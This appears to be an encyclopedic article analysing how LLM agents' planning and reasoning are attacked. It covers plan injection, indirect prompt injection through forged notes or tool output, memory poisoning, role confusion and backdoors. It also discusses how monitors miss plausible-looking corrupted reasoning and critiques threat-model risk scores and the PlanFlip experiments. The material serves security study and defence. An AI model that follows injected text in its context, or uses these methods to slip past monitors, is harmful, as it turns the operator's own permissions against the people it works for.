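# Planning and reasoning exploitation in LLM agents

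## How an agent plans and where an attacker can reach it

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a database or a company's firewall. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after returning text, an agent breaks the goal into steps, reasons about them in writing, acts, reads the result and continues, often with nobody checking in between. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, lists planning and reasoning, memory, and tool use as the core capabilities of such systems.

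Planning and reasoning exploitation means attacking the way an agent works out what to do. An attacker who corrupts the plan, the reasoning or the stored information both depend on can make the agent do damage with its own legitimate permissions, without having to breach a firewall. Some published threat models give these attacks high risk scores, but it is unclear how much evidence supports those scores.

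### A network-monitoring agent

An agent might monitor a company's network. It reads telemetry (running measurements such as delay, bandwidth and request counts), compares it with past traffic, decides what is happening and acts, for instance by alerting an engineer or changing a firewall rule. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) presents a prototype of this kind, built around a language model, with a dashboard where an administrator can accept or override its decisions.

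Now suppose someone launches a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood the company's servers with requests until real customers can't get through. A crude flood shows up as a sudden spike on one server, but a more careful attacker spreads the requests evenly and increases them in stages, so that the flood resembles load balancing, the routine distribution of requests among servers to avoid overloading any of them. Although every figure the agent reads is accurate, it concludes that the network is rebalancing and either does nothing or, worse, raises its alert thresholds to match the higher traffic.

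Zambare and colleagues list this case in one line of a table of threats but did not test it. They ran two other tests, overloading the agent with replayed attack traffic and tampering with its log of past events. The example helps locate the weak points, but it is not evidence of how often they fail.

### The loop of reasoning, acting and observing

A common design for agents goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. At step t the agent has a context, which is the running history of what it has observed (o) and done (a):

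c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

The language model picks the next action based on that context. Yao and colleagues added the option of producing a "thought" instead of an action. A thought is free text that breaks down the goal, notes progress or revises the plan. It changes nothing in the outside world, so no observation comes back. It is only added to the context, giving c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought), and can influence the next action only as text that the model reads.

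In the network agent, a turn of the loop might begin with the observation that requests have risen by 40 percent on every server. The agent's next thought is that an even rise suggests rebalancing, so it should check the history. Its action is to query the traffic log, which shows a similar rise some weeks earlier. The agent adds that result to its context and begins the next turn.

Yao and colleagues tried this with PaLM-540B, a Google model. The method beat approaches based on imitation and reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several lookups, it scored slightly lower than written reasoning without actions (27.4 against 29.4 percent correct). In a sample of HotpotQA answers checked by hand, 23 percent of the failures came from searches that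 returned nothing useful, even though nobody had tampered with them, and the model had a hard time recovering. Yao and colleagues also showed that a person could correct an agent mid-task by editing its thoughts. An attacker who can get text into the same place could use the same method to redirect the agent.

Researchers dispute how much the thoughts contribute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the task, rather than to the content of the thoughts or their interleaving with actions. It reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, disrupted the results. The critique concerns prompting with worked examples, and it may not apply to models that developers have since trained to reason before they act. Even if the thoughts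 contribute little, an agent that reacts to the wording of its context is open to manipulation by anyone who can add text to that context.

### The plan as a function

Other agents write the whole plan before doing anything, a pattern known as plan-then-execute. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) describes a version with three roles. A planner turns the goal into an ordered list of steps, an executor carries them out, and a critic compares the plan and its results with the goal and returns a verdict of aligned, drifted or unsafe. One model often fills all three roles because that is cheaper and simpler.

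Wang writes the plan as a function:

π = P(g, x, r), where π = [s_1, …, s_n]

Here g is the goal, x is the context and r is the role the developer has assigned to the planner. For the network agent, g might be "keep the service available", x the telemetry, alert history and any maintenance notes, and r "monitoring agent with permission to adjust thresholds and firewall rules". An outside attacker can add content ε to the material the planner reads, but can't edit g. The planner then computes P(g, x ⊕ ε, r), where ⊕ means "with the addition of", and may produce a quite different plan for the same goal.

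Given accurate context, the agent might plan to compare traffic with last month's, identify the sources, limit their traffic and alert an engineer. If an attacker adds a forged note saying that a rebalancing is due this afternoon, the agent might instead plan to match the rise to the note, widen the thresholds and log the event as routine. Each of these steps still sounds like a way to keep the service available. In *Securing Agentic AI* (a different work from Zambare's, with the same main title), Narajala and Narayan (2025) claim more generally that small changes to the context can change how an agent breaks down its goal and which action it picks. They describe their framework as mainly theoretical.

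Wang also argues that the planning stage is the most valuable place to attack. An injection into one tool call corrupts at most one of a plan's n steps, whereas an injection into the planner's context can corrupt all of them. This holds if the executor follows a fixed list of steps that don't depend on one another. It doesn't hold for a ReAct agent, which keeps every observation in its context, so a false entry at step two can shape every later decision. A ReAct agent is therefore exposed each time it reads something, while a plan-then-execute agent is most exposed before its first step.

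The network agent has at least four places where corruption can enter:

| Point of corruption | What the attacker does | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Plants a note about a scheduled rebalancing | Drops the step that would limit the traffic |
| Reasoning | Shapes the flood to look like load balancing | Reads true figures and draws a false conclusion |
| Memory | Alters the alert history, or fills it with small harmless bursts | Compares the flood with the past and finds nothing unusual |
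| Sequence of actions | Forges a trigger for an emergency procedure | Opens a firewall rule before checking who asked for it |

Plan injection is an attack that inserts, replaces or reorders steps in an agent's plan. Goal hijacking is the broader term for making an agent pursue an aim its user did not set. OWASP describes a direct and an indirect form of plan injection. In the direct form, the attacker tells the agent to drop its instructions and chain tools together for some other purpose. In the indirect form, a tool's output contains the instruction. An attacker can also work gradually, slipping in small sub-goals over time so that the agent drifts from its original goal while its reasoning still looks logical.

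### Indirect prompt injection

A language model receives the goal, the developer's instructions, the web page and the log entry as one run of text, even though the notation P(g, x, r) lists the goal and the context separately. Most of the attacks on agents exploit this lack of separation.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that a third party could carry out prompt injection remotely by placing instructions in material that the system would later retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection. Until then, most people had thought of prompt injection as something a user typed into a chatbot. They demonstrated the attack on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Text on a web page could steer the model that summarised it, even when the text was invisible to a person reading the page.

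Greshake and colleagues also classified the ways an attacker can deliver the injected text. The attacker can leave it on a public page or in a code repository for the system to fetch, send it directly, for example by email, or trick a user into pasting it. The attacker can also use a short injection to instruct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which makes the attack harder to spot. The researchers observed that an attacker may only need to give the model a goal, because the model can work out the steps itself. This is a concern for planning agents, which developers build to work out steps.

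Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers learned to fix this by keeping commands and data apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is misleading because current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported the centre's warning that defenders may never close this class of vulnerability completely and should work on limiting the damage.

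How badly do models separate the two? Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a measure. Treat a model M as taking an instruction s and some data d. Take a short probe q, which is itself a request, and put it first in the data and then in the instruction. The separation score is the average difference between the two outputs:

sep(M) = E[ D( M(s, q + d), M(s + q, d) ) ]

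D is any measure of the difference between two output distributions. A model that just concatenates its inputs scores zero because its output is the same whichever input the probe came from.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues approximated it using probes whose one-word answers are unlikely to appear by chance. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the model's answer contains "murder", the model has treated the data as an instruction. Among the cases where the word appears when the probe is in the instruction, the practical score is the share where it doesn't appear when the probe is in the data.

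Across 9,160 such items, nine models scored between 13.3 and 73.2 percent with no special precautions, and GPT-4 scored 20.8. A better prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3 percent, though it had helped to generate the test items, which Zverev and colleagues flag as a possible advantage. Fine-tuning raised the average of the seven open models to 95.5 percent but cut the share of legitimate probes they answered from 67.8 to 50.0 percent. The models are old and these scores are now outdated, but the pattern within model families may last longer. The larger or newer model tended to score lower, perhaps because it could do both tasks at once.

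More recent work suggests a mechanism. Developers mark each stretch of text with a role tag (system, user, tool output, the model's own reasoning) and train models to give each role its proper authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to identify these tags from models' internal activations. They used identical passages in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tested text that was written in the style of a user but tagged as tool output. In one model, the style outweighed the tag, and the classifier assigned a probability of 87.6 percent to "user" and 9.3 percent to "tool".

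Models have, however, become better at resisting familiar attacks since 2023. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary fake user command in a web page, the attack succeeded 0 to 2 percent of the time against all but one of the models they tested, and 26 percent of the time against the exception. They attribute this resistance to training that taught models to recognise familiar attacks but not to track where text came from. The same models followed the hidden text when it took an unfamiliar form. If they are right, a model's resistance to known injections is weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

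Separating instructions from data would not protect the network agent. The forged maintenance note may contain an instruction, but the disguised flood is only data, and the agent treats it as data. The attacker has made that data misleading, so a model with a perfect separation score could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Who the attacker is

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, distinguishes attackers by where they stand.

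An **outsider** has no access to the system but plants material for the agent to read, such as a forged note. Chu points out that most agents treat tool results as authoritative when planning, although these results come from the outside environment, their least trustworthy source.

A **malicious user** has legitimate but limited access and can set the agent's goal directly, so the attack is to get the agent to exceed limits that its developer or operator imposed. For example, a contractor with dashboard access might get the network agent to treat a range of addresses as trusted.

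A **supply-chain attacker** alters a component of the agent, such as the model, a tool or a software library. This attacker can plant a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Tampering with the agent's stored data, as Zambare and colleagues did with the log file, requires the same kind of inside access.

Memory makes these distinctions less clear. OWASP describes an attacker who gradually alters a security system's memory so that the system classes malicious activity as normal. An outsider might do this to the network agent without accessing any files, by sending a slightly larger burst of traffic each week until the agent's own records make such bursts look normal. Chu's survey stresses that memory also allows an attack to be delayed. The agent stores something that looks harmless in one session and acts on it weeks later, so neither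 session contains evidence of the whole attack.

Criminals who run their own agents are a separate case. Someone who sets an agent to write phishing emails has supplied g themselves, so the agent is working as its operator intends and its plan has not been corrupted. Chu leaves such misuse to a different literature. The defences also differ, because the operator does not want to stop the misuse.

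### Traces, monitors and success rates

A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the goal to the last action. Its execution trace is the stored record: the inputs, the plan, the tool calls, their results and, where the developer keeps it, the written reasoning. The observability layer is the part of an agent system that records runs and makes them searchable and measurable. A monitor is whatever examines the records or the live actions and raises an alert or stops the run, and it can be a program, another model or a person. (The network agent monitors a network. A monitor in this sense would watch the agent.)

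Zambare and colleagues recommend storing inputs, intermediate reasoning, tool calls and outputs where nobody can alter them afterwards. OWASP treats gaps in this record as a threat in their own right, because an attacker may find ways to trigger actions that the log barely records.

Even a complete trace would not expose the disguised flood to a monitor that searches for banned commands, because the trace would hold accurate telemetry, a plausible thought about load balancing and no forbidden action. To catch the attack, the monitor would have to check the agent's conclusion against a source the attacker can't reach, such as the load balancer's configuration record. Flagging every odd conclusion would cause too many false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, meaning that the monitor flags 1 percent of harmless runs, a company with 10,000 harmless runs a day would get 100 false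 alarms daily.

Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The rate depends on how they define that aim. For the hidden web-page command, Ye and colleagues counted a success when the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server, a yes-or-no outcome. Wang counted a success when the critic judged that the plan had drifted or become unsafe. This is a strange choice because Wang also defines the attacker's objective as changing the plan while the critic still reports no problem, so an attack that fully meets the objective counts as a failure. With GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the success rate never exceeded 5 percent, while a separate measure showed attacked plans differing from the originals by as much as 77 percent of their steps. Some of that difference may be harmless, since a planner can produce different steps on two attempts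 even without an attack, but the success rate alone would make both models look safe.

The success rate also depends on who is attacking. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers routinely reached 100 percent against models with near-perfect benchmark scores, because people, unlike a fixed list of test prompts, adapt after a failure. Even without adapting, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 2 percent chance of success, has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The rate does not measure how much harm a success would do, or how likely anyone is to try.

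## How threat models classify and rate attacks on planning

Security teams use threat modelling to estimate how likely attacks are and how much harm they could do. They review a system's design, list what an attacker could do to each part and decide which problems to fix first. OWASP reduces the exercise to four questions about what the team is building, what could go wrong, how to respond and whether the response is good enough.

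Published ratings of attacks on planning rest mostly on expert judgement, because agents are too new to have much of a record of past attacks. Teams modelling threats to ordinary software have a long record to check their answers against. A high rating for an attack on planning shows that experts are worried about it, but it is weaker evidence than a measured attack.

STRIDE, an older and widely used method, sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It can be applied to agents, though not very helpfully. Narajala and Narayan classify the hijacking of an agent's reasoning as tampering, but they classify the corruption of its goals and memory the same way, so a defender learns little from the label. Zambare and colleagues argue that STRIDE treats a system's architecture as static, whereas an agent changes its behaviour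 as it runs.

### The seven layers of MAESTRO

MAESTRO is a threat-modelling framework for agents that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published in February 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers, so that a team can work out where a threat arises and put a control there. Zambare and colleagues applied the layers to their network-monitoring prototype:

1. Foundation models: the language model that interprets the traffic.
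2. Data operations: the pipelines that collect and filter telemetry.
3. Agent frameworks: the planning and execution logic that decides which detection or analysis module to call.
4. Deployment and infrastructure: the server, interfaces and containers that the agent runs on.
5. Evaluation and observability: the performance logs, anomaly measurements and dashboards.
6. Security and compliance: authentication, access controls and auditing.
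7. Agent ecosystem: the connections to human operators and other agents.

Planning sits in layer 3, but the model in layer 1 writes the plan as text. If a forged maintenance note changes the plan, the attacker has exploited both the model, which gave the note too much authority, and the framework, which passed the note to the planner. A defender could reasonably assign the attack to either layer and try to fix it in either.

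OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but chose not to organise its own threat list around it. OWASP reasoned that such methods can deter newcomers and that MAESTRO also covers conventional machine-learning and application threats, which OWASP deals with in other guides.

### A score of 18 out of 27

Zambare and colleagues list ten threats to their agent and score each one with a formula:

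R = P × I × E

The risk score multiplies likelihood (P), impact (I) and exploitability (E), each rated Low (1), Medium (2) or High (3). Exploitability covers how exposed the system is, what access an attacker needs and how complex the attack is. Planning and reasoning exploitation is High in likelihood, High in impact and Medium in exploitability, so its score is 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

A score of 18 is the second-highest possible, although it is only two-thirds of the maximum of 27. The score is the product of three ratings from 1 to 3, so it can take only ten values, none of them between 18 and 27. If the raters had judged these attacks one step easier to carry out, the score would have been 27, and if they had judged them one step harder, it would have been 9, equal to the lowest score in the paper.

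Resource exhaustion has the highest score, 27. Planning and reasoning exploitation ties for second with chain-of-thought manipulation and multi-agent exploitation. Four threats score 12, and goal manipulation and knowledge base poisoning score 9. In their worked examples, Zambare and colleagues treat a score of 8 as moderate and a score of 9 as high priority. By that standard all ten threats are high priority, so the label doesn't help a team choose between them.

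Nine of the ten threats have an impact of High, so the impact rating barely separates them, and their order depends on likelihood and exploitability. These two factors overlap. Attackers will probably use an easy attack more often than a hard one, so the formula may count ease twice. Zambare and colleagues say they rated all three factors by how far each threat could interfere with the agent's critical capabilities. This is a sensible basis for rating impact, but it doesn't measure how often an attack will happen. They report no attack frequencies and do not say how many people did the rating.

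Chain-of-thought manipulation is also hard to distinguish from planning and reasoning exploitation. In the paper's example of the first, an agent mistakes an attack for a routine backup. Its example of the second is the flood disguised as load balancing. In both, the attacker misleads the agent by making hostile activity look routine. Both threats score 18, but the matching scores look more like the same judgement made twice than independent findings.

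### What multiplication does to ratings

Multiplying the ratings adds a problem of its own. Low, Medium and High are ranks. They put threats in order, but they don't say whether High is three times as bad as Low or fifty times. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are a convention, and someone else could just as reasonably use 1, 2 and 5. Doing so changes the ranking:

- Goal manipulation (High, High, Low) goes from 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 to 5 × 5 × 1 = 25.
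- Memory and context manipulation (Medium, High, Medium) goes from 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 to 2 × 5 × 2 = 20.

Goal manipulation is the lesser risk on the first scale and the greater risk on the second, even though the underlying judgements about both threats are the same. A team that funded its defences in order of rank would therefore spend its money differently depending on which scale it used.

Planning and reasoning exploitation keeps its position whatever increasing positive numbers stand for the three ranks. It stays behind resource exhaustion, tied with the same two threats and ahead of the rest. But the gap between scores doesn't measure how much riskier one threat is than another, so a score of 18 against 9 doesn't show that attacks on planning are twice as risky as goal manipulation. The ranking also still depends on the original ratings being right.

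Multiplication makes more sense when the inputs are real quantities. If P were the number of attempts in a year, E the share that succeed and I the average cost of a success, the product would be the expected yearly loss. For example, 50 attempts with a 2 percent success rate and a cost of $10,000 per success would give an expected loss of $10,000 a year. Experiments could provide estimates of E, and incident reports could provide estimates of P, but Zambare and colleagues have neither for attacks on planning. They also define P as the probability that the threat occurs, rather than the probability that someone tries it, so a measured E would not fit neatly into their formula.

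### Conflicting layers and two tests of other threats

The paper contains two tables that assign the threats to MAESTRO layers. Both list agent frameworks as the main layer for planning and reasoning exploitation, but they differ on where the damage spreads. One lists foundation models and observability, and the other lists observability and security. A defender using the first table would look for a control in the model, while a defender using the second would look to access rules and auditing. The tables also give different main layers for four of the other threats.

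This matters for the scores because Zambare and colleagues say they considered the spread between layers when assigning priorities. It could also matter for defence. Chu, who uses a different set of seven layers, claims to prove that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack confined to another. If something similar holds for MAESTRO, assigning an attack to the wrong layer could lead a team to build a control that cannot detect it.

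In the first of two tests on their prototype, Zambare and colleagues examined resource exhaustion, the only threat with the maximum score. They replayed recorded denial-of-service traffic five times at 10,000 packets per second and measured how often the agent's dashboard updated. Updates normally came every seven or eight seconds, but under load the longest gap grew to more than 13 seconds. (One passage says the interval grew about 13-fold, but the figures elsewhere are closer to a doubling.) The delay of a few seconds is a real effect, but a modest one for a threat rated so highly.

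In the second test, on memory poisoning, the researchers manually added 20 false records of severe attacks to the agent's history file. A module that uses this history to decide how long to record network traffic inferred that the network was under heavy threat. Its earlier choices had included 34 seconds, but it now chose much longer durations. The recordings became very large, and the analysis slowed down and used more memory and processing power.

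Zambare and colleagues describe this second attack, knowledge base poisoning, as "low-effort, high-impact", yet they rate its exploitability as Low. They may mean that editing the file is easy once an attacker has access, but that getting access is hard. That would be reasonable, but a single number can't show the distinction. If they had rated exploitability High instead, this threat would have ranked joint first instead of joint last.

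They mark both risks as "validated", which is fair only in the sense that each attack had an effect on the prototype. Testing planning on the same prototype might not have shown much, because some of its decisions, especially on escalating alerts, still follow fixed rules, as they acknowledge. This gives an attacker less reasoning to corrupt than in a system that plans freely.

Some of the paper's citations are another reason for caution. It cites a 2021 paper by Talla and colleagues as evidence that MAESTRO is effective at finding planning problems, but that paper was published four years before MAESTRO. It also cites a newspaper article about "ethics washing" to support a recommendation to verify the planner.

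### A second set of ratings

Narajala and Narayan, security specialists at Amazon Web Services who wrote independently of their jobs, published their threat model in April 2025, a few months before Zambare's. They describe nine threats and rate each for likelihood, impact and difficulty of detection. They don't multiply the ratings, so they avoid the arithmetic problems of doing so.

Their closest match to planning and reasoning exploitation is reasoning path hijacking. An attacker puts contradictions, biases or misleading information into the agent's context so that it reaches a harmful conclusion through steps that still look logical. In their example, an attacker adds conflicting financial criteria to the documents an agent processes. The agent then approves transactions that break compliance rules and writes a justification that passes superficial checks.

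They rate this threat High in likelihood and Critical in impact. High likelihood means that the attack exploits common weaknesses, needs little access or knowledge, and may be possible to automate. This mostly describes how easy the attack is, so it overlaps with exploitability in Zambare's formula. The two papers therefore agree less than the word "High" suggests, since Zambare and colleagues rate the exploitability of planning attacks as only Medium. Critical impact means a fundamental compromise of the system's core function or security, or a major financial or reputational loss.

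The paper rates the attack's difficulty of detection as "Severe", which is a level on its impact scale but not on its detection scale. The detection scale runs from Low through Medium and High to Extreme. "Severe" may be a slip, but it leaves unclear whether the paper means High or Extreme. High would mean that a defender with specialised tools could find the attack, perhaps late. Extreme would mean that the attack looks like normal operation unless someone does a deep forensic analysis. A company deciding whether to pay for monitoring would want to know which applies. The paper also rates the likelihood of the manipulation of human trust as "Very High", on a scale that stops at High.

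Narajala and Narayan compiled their list by reviewing research from 2023 to 2025 and reasoning about how common agent designs could fail. They also asked a panel of seven security researchers and AI practitioners to comment on the categories, the feasibility of the attacks and their relevance to real deployments. The paper does not report whether the panel members rated the threats independently or how far they agreed. It examines incidents such as prompt injection against GitHub Copilot and the case of Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that hostile users quickly pushed into inappropriate output. Tay did not plan or call tools, so its case offers little evidence about attacks on planners.

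They acknowledge that they did no extensive attack testing on live systems, and call for such testing and for better ways to quantify the risks. Their selection method also pushes the ratings up. They gave priority to threats with serious consequences for companies and no widely adopted defence, so it isn't surprising that seven of the nine have a likelihood of High or above and that none is Low. A security team can use the list to decide what to investigate, but can't conclude from it that attacks on planning are unusually likely compared with threats left off it.

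### OWASP's categories

OWASP's threat list puts attacks on planning under "Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation" (T6). OWASP identifies this threat by asking whether the agent decides for itself which steps to take. T6 matters much less if a developer has fixed the steps in code. The question is useful to ask before rating any attack, since the same attack can be serious for one agent and almost irrelevant to another. The T6 entry gives a description, example scenarios and defences, but no likelihood or impact rating.

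OWASP's T6 is a broad category. Besides gradual, direct and indirect plan injection, it includes a "reflection loop trap", in which an attacker triggers endless self-analysis so that the agent never acts. It also includes attacks on an agent's self-improvement, which teach it harmful patterns that build up over time. Zambare and colleagues would spread these attacks across several threats, with ratings that run from the bottom of their table to the top: goal manipulation (9), planning and reasoning exploitation (18) and, for the endless loop, resource exhaustion (27).

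T6 also overlaps with tool misuse, which OWASP lists as a separate threat. OWASP says agent hijacking is a common way to carry out T6, but describes it under tool misuse. If an injected instruction makes an agent email out a customer list, an analyst could file the incident under either category, so incident counts by category depend on such choices.

In December 2025, OWASP also released a top ten for agent applications. Its first entry is Agent Goal Hijack, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) summarises as malicious content changing an agent's objectives or decision path. More than 100 security researchers contributed to the list, and experts from bodies including the US standards institute NIST and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated it. TechRepublic reports that the list draws on real incidents, which would give it a firmer basis than theory alone. But the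 entry covers much more than planning. A hidden instruction that causes one unwanted tool call could count as a goal hijack even if the agent had no plan to corrupt. The entry's top ranking is therefore better evidence about prompt injection in general than about plan injection.

### Separating known threats from tested ones

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, took a different approach. They reviewed 66 studies and grouped the threats into 32 families without rating likelihood or impact. They describe each family along four dimensions:

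T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the part of the system that the attack affects, B is the boundary where hostile material enters or spreads, P is the security property that fails, and A is the type of agent architecture on which researchers have tested the attack. For the forged maintenance note, S would be reasoning and planning, B the boundary between the agent and its environment, and P the integrity of the agent's goal. If researchers had tested the attack only on single agents, A would be single-agent.

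This avoids some of the problems with layers, because an attack can have several labels along each dimension and doesn't have to be assigned to either the model or the framework. The labels don't record the order of events, though, so they wouldn't show whether a false note reached the plan directly or after a month in memory.

Baek and colleagues then examined 22 studies that had carried out attacks and released at least some code, prompts, data or evaluation scripts. Sixteen tested single agents, six tested groups of agents, and only seven of the 22 evaluated a defence. The studies concentrate on prompts and reasoning, memory, and tools, with relatively little on human oversight or on attacks that last across sessions. Attacks on reasoning are thus among the better-studied threats, at least in this selection. Baek and colleagues caution that the selection leaves out studies without public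 materials and that more studies do not necessarily mean better evidence.

They also separate three outcomes that researchers often call attack success. In model compromise, the attack changes what the model writes. In agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, state, plan or chosen action. System impact requires a verifiable change outside the agent, such as an altered firewall rule. A Critical impact rating assumes that the attack achieves system impact. An experiment that shows only a changed plan has established agent compromise, and a permission check or a human reviewer might still stop the harmful step.

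### How the categories match up

The matches below are approximate because none of these works divides the threats exactly as attack experiments do. Thought injection is an attack whose text imitates the agent's own written reasoning.

| Exploit class in experiments | Zambare and colleagues (score) | Narajala and Narayan (likelihood, impact) | OWASP threat list; top ten | Baek and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
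| Plan injection | Planning and reasoning exploitation (18); goal manipulation (9) | Reasoning path hijacking (High, Critical) | Intent breaking and goal manipulation; Agent Goal Hijack | Goal/intent manipulation; instruction/intent hijacking |
| Thought injection | Chain-of-thought manipulation (18) | Reasoning path hijacking (High, Critical) | Intent breaking and goal manipulation; Agent Goal Hijack | Reasoning/planning subversion |
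| Harmful sequence of permitted actions | Critical system interaction (12) | Unauthorised action execution (High, Critical) | Tool misuse; Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Cross-tool exploitation |
| Endless loop | Resource exhaustion (27) | Computational resource manipulation (High, Medium) | Intent breaking or resource overload; no close match | Reasoning availability |
| Memory poisoning | Memory and context manipulation (12); knowledge base poisoning (9) | Memory poisoning and belief loops (High, Severe) | Memory poisoning; Memory and Context Poisoning | Memory/knowledge poisoning |
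| Backdoor | Supply chain compromise (12) | No close match | Supply chain compromise; Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Reasoning/planning subversion; component compromise |

Both sets of ratings treat attacks on reasoning as serious, but they differ on other threats. Resource exhaustion is the worst threat in Zambare's table, while Narajala and Narayan give it their lowest impact rating and consider it easy to detect. Memory poisoning is in the lower half of Zambare's scores, but Narajala and Narayan rate it High in likelihood, Severe in impact and Extreme in difficulty of detection. Some of the disagreement may reflect the systems they had in mind, since a network monitor that falls behind during an attack fails at its main job, while a slow document-processing agent is mostly an inconvenience.

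A threat can appear in all of these works because each group of researchers read the earlier ones, so their agreement about reasoning is not independent. Narajala and Narayan drew on both MAESTRO and OWASP's list when they chose their threats, and Zambare and colleagues built their analysis on MAESTRO. Baek and colleagues cite Narajala and Narayan as a source for several threat families, including goal hijacking.

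In a survey of 116 papers, Chu instead places the most severe threats in coordination between agents, the wider supply chain and governance, particularly where an attack builds up across sessions or has no visible starting point. Only 6.3 percent of the survey's classifications fell into that area. However, Chu sorted the papers alone and did not formally check whether a second person would have sorted them the same way.

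## Experiments that change the plan before the first step

Since the first threat models for agents appeared, researchers have attacked planners directly and measured how often the attacks succeed. Success rates range from under 2 percent to over 90 percent. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the experimenters let the attacker do and what they counted as a success.

### How one change spreads through a plan

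Suppose traffic rises and the network agent writes a five-step plan:

1. Compare today's traffic with last month's.
2. List the addresses behind the rise.
3. Remove known customers from the list.
4. Limit traffic from the addresses that remain.
5. Send a report to the engineer on duty.

An attacker who corrupts only the last tool call, for instance by altering the contact list, makes the agent send the report to the wrong person, but by then the agent has already limited the flood. An attacker who plants a false note in the planner's context, claiming that a range of addresses belongs to a business partner, can get the planner to write step 3 as "remove known customers and the partner's range". The executor then follows the plan perfectly, but step 4 no longer affects the attacker's machines, even though its wording is unchanged, and step 5 sends a reassuring report.

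Wang's PlanFlip study measures this spread with two formulas and treats them as the same quantity:

κ = (number of positions where the plans differ) / n

StepShift = d_edit(π*, π̂) / max(|π*|, |π̂|)

Here π* is the plan that the planner writes without an attack and π̂ the plan it writes under attack. The edit distance, d_edit, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one plan into the other. If the software compares steps as exact text, the formulas give these results for the five-step plan:

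| Change to the plan | Positions changed | Edit distance | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new first step copies the firewall rules to an outside server | 5 of 5 (1.00) | 1 of 6 (0.17) | The rules leak, and the original five steps run as intended |
| Step 3 also removes the attacker's addresses | 1 of 5 (0.20) | 1 of 5 (0.20) | The flood continues and the engineer hears that it is over |
| Every step has new wording but the same meaning | 5 of 5 (1.00) | 5 of 5 (1.00) | None |

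Neither measure reflects how harmful a plan is. The reworded plan scores highest on both, and the plan that lets the flood through scores only 0.20.

Attacks that add a step and leave the rest of the plan unchanged are common. *SecPO* (2026), which trains a model to resist injections, audits 140 attacks that still succeeded on one benchmark. In 75 of them, the agent also completed the user's task. The injected text often presented the attacker's action as a step the task required.

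A corrupted plan does damage only if the agent follows it, and agents don't always follow their plans. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) points out that in current systems the plan is text in the model's context, and nothing outside the model enforces it. The paper reports that agents stopped before completing their plans in 56 execution traces, 38.1 percent of those it examined. In its example, the agent declared an answer after the first search failed, so steps 2 to 6 never ran.

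### Four attacks on nine models

PlanFlip tested nine models on four tasks: a financial report, a medical information request, a coding job and a travel plan. In each run a single model acted as planner, executor and critic, and the tools were simulated. Wang ran 3,479 episodes, some without an attack. In the rest, one piece of forged text went into the planner's input:

- **Goal substitution:** a forged summary of the user's preferences claims that the user really wants something else.
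- **Priority inversion:** a forged compliance check demands that an extra step come first.
- **Context pollution:** forged entries from a knowledge base supply false facts.
- **Role confusion:** a forged settings update gives the agent a different role, with different limits.

None of these texts tells the model to ignore its instructions, and a filter that searched for typical injection phrases caught none of them.

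Wang reports an attack success rate of 68 percent for GPT-5, the highest of the nine models, compared with 57 percent for Qwen-Plus and 41 percent for Grok-3. Wang concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions that look official. The attack never succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and did not change its plans.

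The appendices also report results for runs without an attack. The table gives unweighted averages of the published figures for six of the models:

| Model | Attacked runs the critic flagged | Harmless runs the critic flagged | StepShift, attacked | StepShift, harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 18% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Plus | 57% | 0% | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 31% | 7% | 0.64 | 0.03 |
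| GPT-4o | 1% | 2% | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Wang counts a success when the critic objects, so GPT-5's score of 68 percent may mean that it is a good critic or just that it objects too readily. It flagged 52 percent of harmless travel plans, which seems inconsistent with the false alarm range of 2 to 18 percent that Wang gives.

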